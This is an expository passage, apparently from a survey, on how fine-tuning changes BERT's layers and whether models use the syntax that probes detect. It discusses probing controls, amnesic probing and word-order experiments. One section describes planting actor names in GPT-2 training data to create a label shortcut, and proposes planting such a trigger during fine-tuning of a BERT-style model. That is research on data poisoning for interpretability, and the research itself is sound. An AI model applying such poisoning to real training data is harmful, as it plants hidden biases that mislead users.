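Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each of its 144 attention heads, they wrote out all the attention weights for an input as one long list, a before fine-tuning and b after it, and computed the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the head distributes its attention exactly as before and 0 if it now attends to entirely different tokens. A head whose weights change from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5.

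The last two layers changed most on every task except Quora Question Pairs. Fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 35.9 points, and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for the gain. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because some of the gain probably came from having a trained classifier on top. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 31.7 on MNLI, no better than guessing among the three labels.

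They had expected fine-tuned heads to focus on linguistically meaningful words. On some tasks, a few heads did attend more to nouns and direct objects, but this attention was negligible compared with that to CLS and to SEP, the token that marks the end of a sentence. The later layers attended mostly to SEP. Rogers and colleagues mention a suggestion that a head attends to SEP when it has nothing to contribute. If that is right, they argue, fine-tuning basically determines what BERT ignores.

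### Restoring and freezing layers

Another approach is to undo the changes and measure the effect. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large, divided its 24 layers into three groups of eight, and reset one group at a time to its pre-trained weights. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Lowest 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Top 8 reset |
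|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE (inference, small dataset) | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Resetting the lowest layers lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, and did not lower the MNLI score. Resetting the top layers reduced performance on both inference tasks to chance. On paraphrases, however, resetting the middle layers hurt performance almost as much as resetting the top ones.

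A reset layer still runs with its pre-trained weights, so the experiment shows only that the model could do without the changes to its lowest layers, and it may still need the layers themselves. The collapse in the last column also does not show where in the network the useful processing took place, because the classifier had learned to work with the fine-tuned top layers and would fail if they produced a different kind of vector.

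In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) avoided this mismatch by freezing layers before fine-tuning instead of resetting them afterwards. They kept the lowest layers of BERT-base at their pre-trained weights and trained the rest together with the classifier. Accuracy on MNLI dropped significantly only when they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, it dropped once three or fewer layers could change. Performance on dependency parsing, the task of producing the grammatical tree, dropped with fewer layers frozen.

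They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. On MNLI, a model with only three layers did comparably well according to their text, although a figure caption gives the number as six. They conclude that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. Together, the two experiments show that BERT can learn most of MNLI by changing only its last two layers, or with only its first few layers present. So the layers that fine-tuning changes need not be the only ones that could do the task.

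### How the vectors move

Vectors from two versions of a network are hard to compare directly, because the same information may lie along different directions. Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares the arrangement of the vectors instead. They took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, first with the pre-trained vectors h and then with the fine-tuned vectors h′. The final score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

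similarity of a layer = corr over all pairs i, j of [cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), cos(h′ᵢ, h′ⱼ)]

The score is near 1 if tokens that were close together before fine-tuning stay close and distant ones stay distant. On Wikipedia sentences, the model fine-tuned on MNLI still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, although probes had already found much of the syntax tree in pre-trained BERT.

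In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped the representations of examples with the same label into clusters and measured the distances between clusters. Fine-tuning BERT-base widened these distances even when a flat boundary could already separate the labels, and it moved the clusters much further in the top layers than in the bottom ones. The new distances still correlated with the old ones, at more than 0.5 even in the higher layers, so Zhou and Srikumar say that fine-tuning only "slightly" changes them. That seems to understate the change, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

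Fine-tuning can also remove distinctions that a task does not require. Zhou and Srikumar tested how well a classifier could use BERT's last layer to identify a preposition's function in its sentence.

| BERT-base fine-tuned on | Average change in the gap around each label | Accuracy on preposition functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition functions | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition roles (a similar task) | +1.02 | 88.53 |
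| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24 |

In part-of-speech tagging, all prepositions have the same label, so the training favoured moving them together. All 40 function labels ended up closer to their neighbours. Something similar could happen to role swaps, though Zhou and Srikumar did not test this. If the labels in a paraphrase dataset hardly ever depend on who lent and who borrowed, fine-tuning on it would do little to keep the two versions of the bicycle sentence apart, and may bring them closer together.

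### Why the changes appear near the output

Merchant and colleagues suggest that the layers closest to the output change most because the training signal weakens as it travels down through the model. The top layers may also be freer to change because they no longer have to predict masked words.

Part of the pattern could also come from the way researchers measure it. Each layer adds its result to its input. Leaving out some details, the vector after layer l is

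h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₗ

where fₗ is what layer l adds. Suppose that fine-tuning changes each of these additions by the same small amount δ. The vector after layer 1 then differs from its old value by δ, and the vector after layer 12 differs by 12δ. The top layer seems to have changed twelve times as much as the bottom one, although every layer changed equally. In a real network the changes point in different directions and partly cancel out, but differences from lower layers still carry over into higher ones. Attention patterns have the same problem, because a head computes them from the vectors it receives.

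Comparing the weights directly avoids the build-up. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compares several BERT models with one another, before and after fine-tuning. The vectors in layers 1 to 6 remained similar across the models, while those in layers 7 to 12 diverged, with the largest distance doubling from 0.06 to 0.12. The weights that control attention stayed about as similar as before, so the vectors in the upper layers can diverge without a matching change in these weights. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of named entity recognition in Arabic and English, compares both the attention patterns and the weights behind them before and after fine-tuning.

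The build-up can't be the whole explanation, because the freezing experiments, which don't depend on it, show that changing the top layers is enough for some tasks. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why higher layers change more.

Changes made by training are different from changes between one layer and the next. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed the vectors through 31 finished models. In the 13 BERT-style models, the path of the vectors bent most sharply 56% of the way through the network on average, compared with 78% in six large text-generating models. These figures describe how a finished model processes its input, so they don't conflict with the finding that fine-tuning mostly changes the end of the network.

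### A changed layer is not necessarily the cause

Merchant and colleagues warn that their similarity scores don't show whether a change in a layer matters for the model's behaviour. A layer can change a great deal without affecting the prediction, for example if the classifier doesn't use the part of the vector that changed. It can also be essential without changing, because pre-training already gave it what the task needs.

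Kovaleva and colleagues separately tested how much each head matters by switching off its learned attention and making it attend equally to every token. On every task, switching off certain heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 points. Switching off the whole first layer's learned attention improved the RTE score by 3.2 points. Two heads mattered in both RTE and STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. They were in layers 2 and 4, far from the layers that had changed most.

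On a random set of inputs, both heads gave high weight to words that appeared in both sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues think the models compared the sentences word by word. That would explain why a model misses role swaps, since the two versions of the bicycle sentence contain the same words. It would also mean that the error comes partly from early layers that fine-tuning hardly changes. But the researchers only inspected the heads by eye and did not test them on swapped names.

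Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, also found signs that early layers matter. They used probe scores from 25 language models to predict each model's performance after fine-tuning. Two probes of the first layer, one for the depth of the grammatical tree and one for whether the object is singular or plural, helped predict performance on all six tasks. But 20 of the 25 models were copies that Zhu and colleagues had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text. The damage could have lowered both the probe scores and the task scores, without one depending on the other.

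### Does fine-tuning erase syntax?

Merchant and colleagues trained the same kinds of probes on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. The second column shows the F1 score before fine-tuning, and the others show the difference from that score in each case. "No context" means the probe received only the starting vectors.

| What the probe predicts | Pre-trained | No context | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
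|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of phrases | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependency labels | 95.5 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Types of names | 96.2 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Most of the losses are small, and many are no larger than the 0.7-point difference between repeated fine-tuning runs. Structural probe scores also dropped only slightly after fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, mainly in the final layer. Merchant and colleagues therefore call fine-tuning a "conservative" process.

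The row for semantic roles is the most relevant to role swaps. Many roles can be guessed from the words alone, so it is fairest to measure the loss against the 13.6 points that context adds. Fine-tuning on MNLI removed about 3% of that gain, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed about 21%. A model fine-tuned on MNLI that misses a role swap probably still has its general information about who did what.

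In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) dispute that fine-tuning is always conservative. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each of six tasks, applied the structural probe to layer 7 at 30 points during each run, and repeated every run five times.

| Fine-tuned on | Effect on the tree in layer 7 |
|---|---|
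| Part-of-speech tagging | Large loss throughout |
| Dependency parsing, constituency parsing | Large gain early on, which then lasted |
| Semantic role labelling | Early loss of about 12 points, then a slow decline |
| Question answering | Moderate, steady loss |
| Paraphrase detection | Small, steady loss |

They conclude that syntax is lost in tagging, strengthened in parsing and mostly preserved in the last three tasks. Although tagging is a grammatical task, it has little need for the syntax tree, because a word and its neighbours are usually enough to determine the word's part of speech.

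"Mostly preserved" is a mild description of a 12-point loss. In Hewitt and Manning's tests, pre-trained BERT-base scored only about 20 points higher than a network with an untrained layer, so 12 points could be more than half of what training added. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues call the loss mild because another measure, which checks whether the distances are in the right order, stayed stable.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models lost syntactic information when fine-tuned on question answering and gained it when fine-tuned on parsing. The most striking losses came from tagging and semantic role labelling, which Merchant and colleagues did not include among their fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning broadly preserves syntax when the task is inference or paraphrase detection, but this does not hold for every task.

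Fine-tuning on semantic role labelling lowers the structural probe's score, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model handles role swaps worse. The task trains a model to identify who did what to whom, and the probe's distances don't distinguish the lender from the borrower. A model could therefore get better at roles while its score on this probe falls.

The losses on actual MNLI or SQuAD inputs could be larger than the table shows. Merchant and colleagues ran their probes on other collections of text, and they found that fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors much more for text from the task's own dataset than for Wikipedia sentences.

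Researchers usually train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. This can hide some changes, because a new probe can find information that has moved to a different part of the vector. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) also applies the old probes, trained before fine-tuning, to the new vectors. The top layers appeared strongly affected by fine-tuning, especially when tested with the old probes. With new probes, scores rose slightly after fine-tuning on paraphrases and fell by 0.100, to 0.735, at layer 11 after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging. Some of the information that seemed lost was therefore still present in a different form.

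### Do the late layers turn names into labels?

These results are consistent with the idea that late layers learn a rule linking names to labels while earlier layers keep syntactic information. They don't confirm it, because none of the experiments so far in this section changed a name.

The closest evidence from a BERT-style model comes from Ghaddar and colleagues, whose test uses names in unexpected senses. In a fine-tuned 24-layer model, they counted the heads in each layer that gave their highest attention weight to the name. Only a few heads did so in the lowest layers, but almost all did in the last two. After they changed the fine-tuning in ways that made the model follow the context more often, fewer heads in the top layers focused on the name. These results fit the idea well, but high attention to a name doesn't prove that the name determined the label, and a model that labels names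 would be expected to attend to them. The published comparison also leaves out the pre-trained model, so the pattern may have existed before fine-tuning.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a more direct test on GPT-2 in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. On new positive reviews, accuracy was 84.1% with the original names and 54.3% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor's name.

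They used path patching to locate the effect. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and on a copy with a neutral name, then repeated one run with a single component's output taken from the other. If the prediction changes, that component matters. The attention heads that affected the label most were in the last two layers and used information about the name that came mainly from the small network in the first layer. Transferring only this path to reviews with neutral names reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

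So late layers can turn a name into a label, at least in GPT-2. BERT might do it differently, because every token can exchange information with every other token at each layer. GPT-2 made its prediction from the last token of the prompt, so information about the name had to reach that token. The experiment also shows only how a fine-tuned model works, not which layers fine-tuning changed.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind that locates entity bias by layer in a BERT-style model. One could begin by planting a link between a name and a label during fine-tuning, as Eshuijs and colleagues did. The tester would then take sentences where the planted name produces the wrong label and a neutral name of the same length produces the right one. With the neutral name in the input, the tester would replace the vectors at the name's position after layer l with those from the planted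 name, and let the remaining layers run. If m is the lead of the wrong label over the right one, the share of the effect that returns is

R(l) = (m_patched − m_neutral) / (m_planted − m_neutral)

Suppose the wrong label leads by 2 with the planted name and trails by 1 with the neutral name. If the wrong label leads by 1.4 after the replacement at layer 9, then R(9) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so the later layers would have produced 80% of the effect from the name's own vectors. If R had already dropped to 0.1 at layer 4, the name's influence would have spread to other tokens long before the final layers.

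This would show where the model uses the name. To find out where it learned to do so, the tester could repeat the fine-tuning while updating only the last two layers and the classifier. If the planted name caused just as many errors, changes to those parts would be enough to create the bias.

Testing role swaps would also require probing each layer for which person is the subject. If the probe identified the new subject in the middle layers but the model's label stayed the same, the tester could retrain only the last layers on swapped pairs. If that corrected the errors on new sentences, the information would already have been available, and the last layers would have been using it incorrectly.

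## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

A probe can read information that has no effect on a model's output. Suppose a paraphrase model represents each pair of sentences as two numbers. The first is 1 if the same person lends the bicycle in both sentences and −1 if not, and the second is the share of words the sentences have in common. A probe that reads the first number can always tell whether the lender is the same. But if the classifier's weights are (0, 1), the first number is multiplied by zero, so swapping the lender and borrower in one sentence can't change the output.

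A high probe score can also be misleading about what the vectors contain. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, or it may rely on something that usually accompanies syntax, such as the identity of the word. Researchers can check for both problems, but to find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the vectors and see what happens to the output.

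### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training each probe a second time on meaningless labels. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Kendall" might always count as a verb and "lent" always as an article, whatever the sentence. There is no pattern to find, so the probe can only memorise a label for each word. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

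selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, the older recurrent network:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the large network can memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3 is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a task closer to syntax, finding each word's head, a network of the same size scored slightly higher with random rules (93.0) than with real trees (92.3).

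Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer's vectors.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity as a measure. It tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, but another test in the same paper ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. That seems right, because vectors that clearly identify each word make random labels easier to memorise, so the score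 on random labels depends on the model too.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. Imagine that a sender has BERT's or ELMo's vectors and the correct labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit so that the receiver can recover every label:

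description length = bits for the probe − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of word i. If the vectors are well organised for the task, a simple probe gives high probabilities and the message is short. With ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random labels, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Over about 950,000 words, that is 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits for choosing among 45 labels without a probe. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels still took more bits.

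Researchers still use control tasks on current models, adapting them to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given internal state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control. A probe for who lent the bicycle would need a similar control, since the lender is usually the first person the sentence names.

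### Does the probe read syntax or something related to it?

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe can therefore label "bicycle" as a noun by recognising the word, even if the vectors don't encode grammatical categories as such.

Their solution is to run the probe backwards. They predict the model's vectors from a list of known features of the text, then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction gets:

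contribution of syntax = error without syntactic features − error with all features

The researchers found that syntactic and lexical features contribute independently, so leaving out syntax makes a difference even when the identity of the words is included. But their syntactic features include word position and sentence length, so some of this contribution may not come from grammar. They also note that their method only examines the vectors and can't show what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

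Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes without the help they get from word meaning. They replaced many words in a set of English test sentences with invented ones that had the right endings, as in "I povicated your briticists very much", and named the results "Jabberwocky" sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The syntax trees stay the same, so a probe that reads only syntax should do as well as before.

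They trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on both kinds. One was a parser, scored by the percentage of links it found. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The other was the structural probe, scored by how well its distances correlated with the true ones. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a program that links each word to the next.

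Despite these results, BERT may encode syntax. With the parser, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used word vectors and positions. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw any conclusion about BERT itself, because the probes were trained on normal sentences and might have done better if trained on nonsense. BERT had never seen the invented words either, so some of the drop could come from BERT rather than the probes.

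In one way, the nonsense sentences are a better guide to role swaps than ordinary text is, because the names "Kendall" and "Peyton" give no more information about who lends and who borrows than two invented words would.

### Removing a property from the vectors

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's vectors and checking whether the model's predictions got worse.

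The removal starts with a linear probe. If the property has two values, the probe has one weight vector w and bases its decision on w · h, where h is BERT's vector for a word. The projection step subtracts the part of h that lies in the direction of w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · h = 3 and ‖w‖² = 1, so h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), and w · h′ = 0. The product becomes zero for every word's vector, so the probe does no better than guessing. Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues train a new probe on the new vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

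They applied it to the last layer of BERT-base and passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts words. In the main experiment, the word to predict was still visible in the input, so BERT normally predicted about 94% of words correctly. Any large change to the vectors could lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after | Word prediction after random removal |
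|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Types of names | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The last two rows clearly show information that a probe finds but the output doesn't depend on, at least at this layer. The output does depend on types of names, since removing them lowered BERT's score by about 11 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 2. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removal, though six properties are too few to establish that in general.

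The row for dependency labels, which include subject and object, matters most for role swaps, but it is also the least convincing. BERT-base's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict masked words, the procedure wiped out the vectors completely, and accuracy was 4.67% whether the removed directions came from the probe or were random.

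Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the main experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their run, accuracy fell further after random removal (to 4.67%) than after removing dependency labels (to 8.74%). By the method's own standard, this result isn't evidence that BERT uses the labels.

They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the one running from the average vector of words with that label to the average vector of all other words. LEACE removes just as few directions and provably leaves no linear information about the labels. For dependency labels, each method removed 41 directions.

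| Method | Word prediction without dependency labels | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.12 | – |
| INLP (repeated) | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 |

Now removing random directions hardly changes accuracy, and removing the dependency labels lowers it moderately. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and trained it to use them, accuracy returned to almost 97%. So BERT seems to use grammatical functions when it predicts words, but the loss is 7 to 15 points rather than the 87 that Elazar and colleagues reported.

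These experiments do not yet show that a paraphrase model uses syntax to detect a role swap. The models had not been fine-tuned, and they only had to reproduce a word from their input. The effect may also be small for names. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech and had BERT predict masked words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on words like "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

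A model does not necessarily use a property in the layers where a probe reads it well. With masked words, probes could accurately read broad parts of speech only from the last layers, but removing this information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing information about where phrases start and end had some effect in layers 5 to 7, although it made no difference at the last layer in the main experiment.

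### A grammatical property that BERT uses

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that a model can't do without the property they removed. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT needs the information that "boy" is singular to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". They used INLP to remove number information from either the noun or the masked verb, at a single layer each time.

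BERT's accuracy dropped when number was removed from the noun, but only up to layer 8, while removing it from the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. The information must therefore have moved from the noun's position to other positions by about layer 8, and Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8.

BERT represents number along different directions in nouns and verbs. To check whether removing any directions would do the same harm, they removed the verb directions from the noun and the noun directions from the verb. This had little effect, so the harm in the main test must come from losing information about number, not just from changing the vectors.

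They also stopped tokens from attending to the noun. Blocking only the verb's attention to it lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Blocking every token's attention to it lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked it in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information seems to reach the verb through other words in the sentence.

This is the strongest evidence here that BERT uses some of the grammatical information it encodes, and it does so largely in the layers where probes find the most syntax. But Kendall and Peyton are both singular, so grammatical number can't distinguish them. Testing a role swap would require the same kind of experiment on a different property.

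### What models do without normal word order

Another approach leaves the vectors alone and changes the text. If a model relied on syntax, scrambling the words should hurt it badly.

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on short texts from experiments on how people predict words. BERT-large gave the expected final word for 35.3% of 34 two-sentence items. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, this fell to 17.4%. About half of its success therefore depended on word order, while the rest may have come from individual words such as "touchdown", which suggests "football" in any order. Rogers and colleagues cite this study for the claim that BERT's predictions "were not altered" by shuffling, but the drop in accuracy contradicts that claim.

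Ettinger also tested role swaps, using 88 sentence openings from an earlier study of people's brain responses. "Served" is a natural ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but not when the waitress and the customer trade places. BERT-base gave the natural ending a higher probability in the original context than in the swapped one in 75.0% of cases, and BERT-large did so in 86.4%. The difference was greater than 0.01 in only 31.8% of cases for BERT-base and 43.2% for BERT-large, whereas the proportion of people who chose the word differed by 0.233 on average.

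So pre-trained BERT responds to who did what, but weakly. Nouns like "waitress" and "customer" also give it a cue that names don't, because waitresses usually serve customers and not the other way round. Ettinger attributes the weak results more to poor knowledge of events and roles than to insensitivity to word order.

There is evidence from pre-training that models can do without syntax. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pre-trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence, then fine-tuned it on normal text.

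| Pre-training | PAWS (Wikipedia part) | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 94.49 | 86.08 | 73.62 |
| Shuffled, some runs of four words kept together | 94.26 | 83.79 | 70.94 |
| Fully shuffled | 89.69 | 82.64 | 68.48 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 58.59 | 71.93 | 53.70 |
| Normal text, model without position vectors | 57.22 | 63.35 | 54.78 |

The fully shuffled model averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one on tasks scored by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pre-training works mostly because the model learns which words occur together, and that the model learns whatever a task requires about word order during fine-tuning.

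The PAWS column is the important one for names, because PAWS consists of sentences with swapped or reordered words. A model that had hardly seen an English sentence in its normal order before fine-tuning got nearly 90% of them right. The model without position vectors did roughly as well as always answering "not a paraphrase", which would score about 56%. Detecting these swaps therefore requires word order but apparently not much syntax from pre-training. Normal pre-training still cuts the error rate almost in half, from 10.3% to 5.5%.

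The experiment shows that a model can do well on these tasks without normal pre-training. Normally pre-trained models may still use their knowledge of syntax, though, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

The shuffled models also did surprisingly well on some trained syntactic probes, in some cases almost matching the normal model, but worse on tests that used the models' own word predictions. This raises another doubt about probes, since those probes may not measure syntax. Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the shuffled models still learn about word order. Part of the reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokeniser split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. This makes the probe results less puzzling, but it doesn't explain the result on PAWS, because a model can't learn who lent what to whom from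 the order of pieces within a word.

According to Rogers and colleagues, Glavaš and Vulić tried the opposite. They gave a model more syntax by training it on grammatical trees before the final fine-tuning, which made little difference to its performance on other tasks. Rogers and colleagues take this result to mean that BERT often doesn't need its syntactic knowledge, but it could equally mean that BERT already had as much syntax as the tasks required. Either way, average scores on standard tasks are a poor test of whether models use syntax, because few of the examples depend on who did what.

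### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, we might expect models with better trees to make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one generate text, seven are encoders (versions of ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), and four are T5 models, which combine the two designs. The 32 models did not include BERT itself.

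The researchers trained three syntax probes on news sentences. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that mostly rotates and rescales the vectors. The third predicts each word's head, so unlike the others it has to get the direction of each link right. The researchers measured the models' grammatical ability with BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs.

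A better model might do well on both measures without one causing the other. To allow for this, they added a control probe that has nothing to do with sentence structure. It takes two words with the same part of speech and estimates how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. They then fitted a line through the 32 models, with and without the control:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntax probe score + β₂ × control probe score

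| Syntax probe | β₁ without the control | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model that scores 10 points higher on the probe scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, and the probe explains at most about 5% of the differences between models (R²). Adding the control lowered the structural probe's slope to 0.109.

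When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant link for only one, the agreement between a word like "himself" and the person it refers to, and with only two of the three probes. They don't trust this result, because the control probe significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms, which has no obvious connection with GloVe distances. With so many comparisons, some such links will appear by chance.

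They also looked at single links between words in four difficult sets of sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because it determines the form of the verb. In three of the four sets, the structural probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

That range looks like a coin toss, but the right baseline depends on how often each is correct. If the probe finds the link in a share a of the sentences and the model prefers the right sentence in a share b, and the two are unrelated, they will agree in

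ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the cases. With a and b both at 60%, that is 52%. With both at 90%, it is 82%. If a model is right exactly half the time, unrelated results will agree in half the cases however good the probe is. The published range therefore fits the idea that the two are unrelated, but it doesn't measure how closely they are related.

Finally, for each model and each set of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the probe recovered better trees for the pairs that the model got right than for those it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed a significant difference of this kind in five or more models.

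### What a comparison between models can show

These results suggest that probes don't reliably predict a model's grammatical ability. This agrees with the review by Graichen and colleagues, which found that probes succeed on phenomena that models handle poorly. The results are weaker evidence that models don't use the syntax trees that probes find.

A comparison across 32 models can miss a real effect. Judging from the slope of 0.133 and its p-value, the true slope is probably between −0.04 and 0.30, so a gain of 3 BLiMP points for every 10 points on the probe is still possible. The comparison could also miss the effect if every model uses syntax equally well. Suppose all 32 models use their trees to find the subject of a verb, and even the worst tree is good enough. Their remaining errors would then come from other causes, such as rare words, and probe scores wouldn't predict them.

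Even a strong correlation would not have shown that models use the syntax that probes find. Larger models might have better trees and better grammar simply because they are larger, and the control probe removes only the part of this effect that shows up in GloVe distances.

Comparing sentences within one model avoids the differences in size and training data between models. If a model uses the subject link, it should make more mistakes where its vectors get the link wrong. The lack of such a pattern in most of the sets is therefore stronger evidence against this use than the flat line across models. But the probe may misread the vectors, and a sentence may be hard for several reasons at once. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change the vectors, so they can't say what would have happened if a link had been different.

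### What would show that a model detects a role swap through syntax

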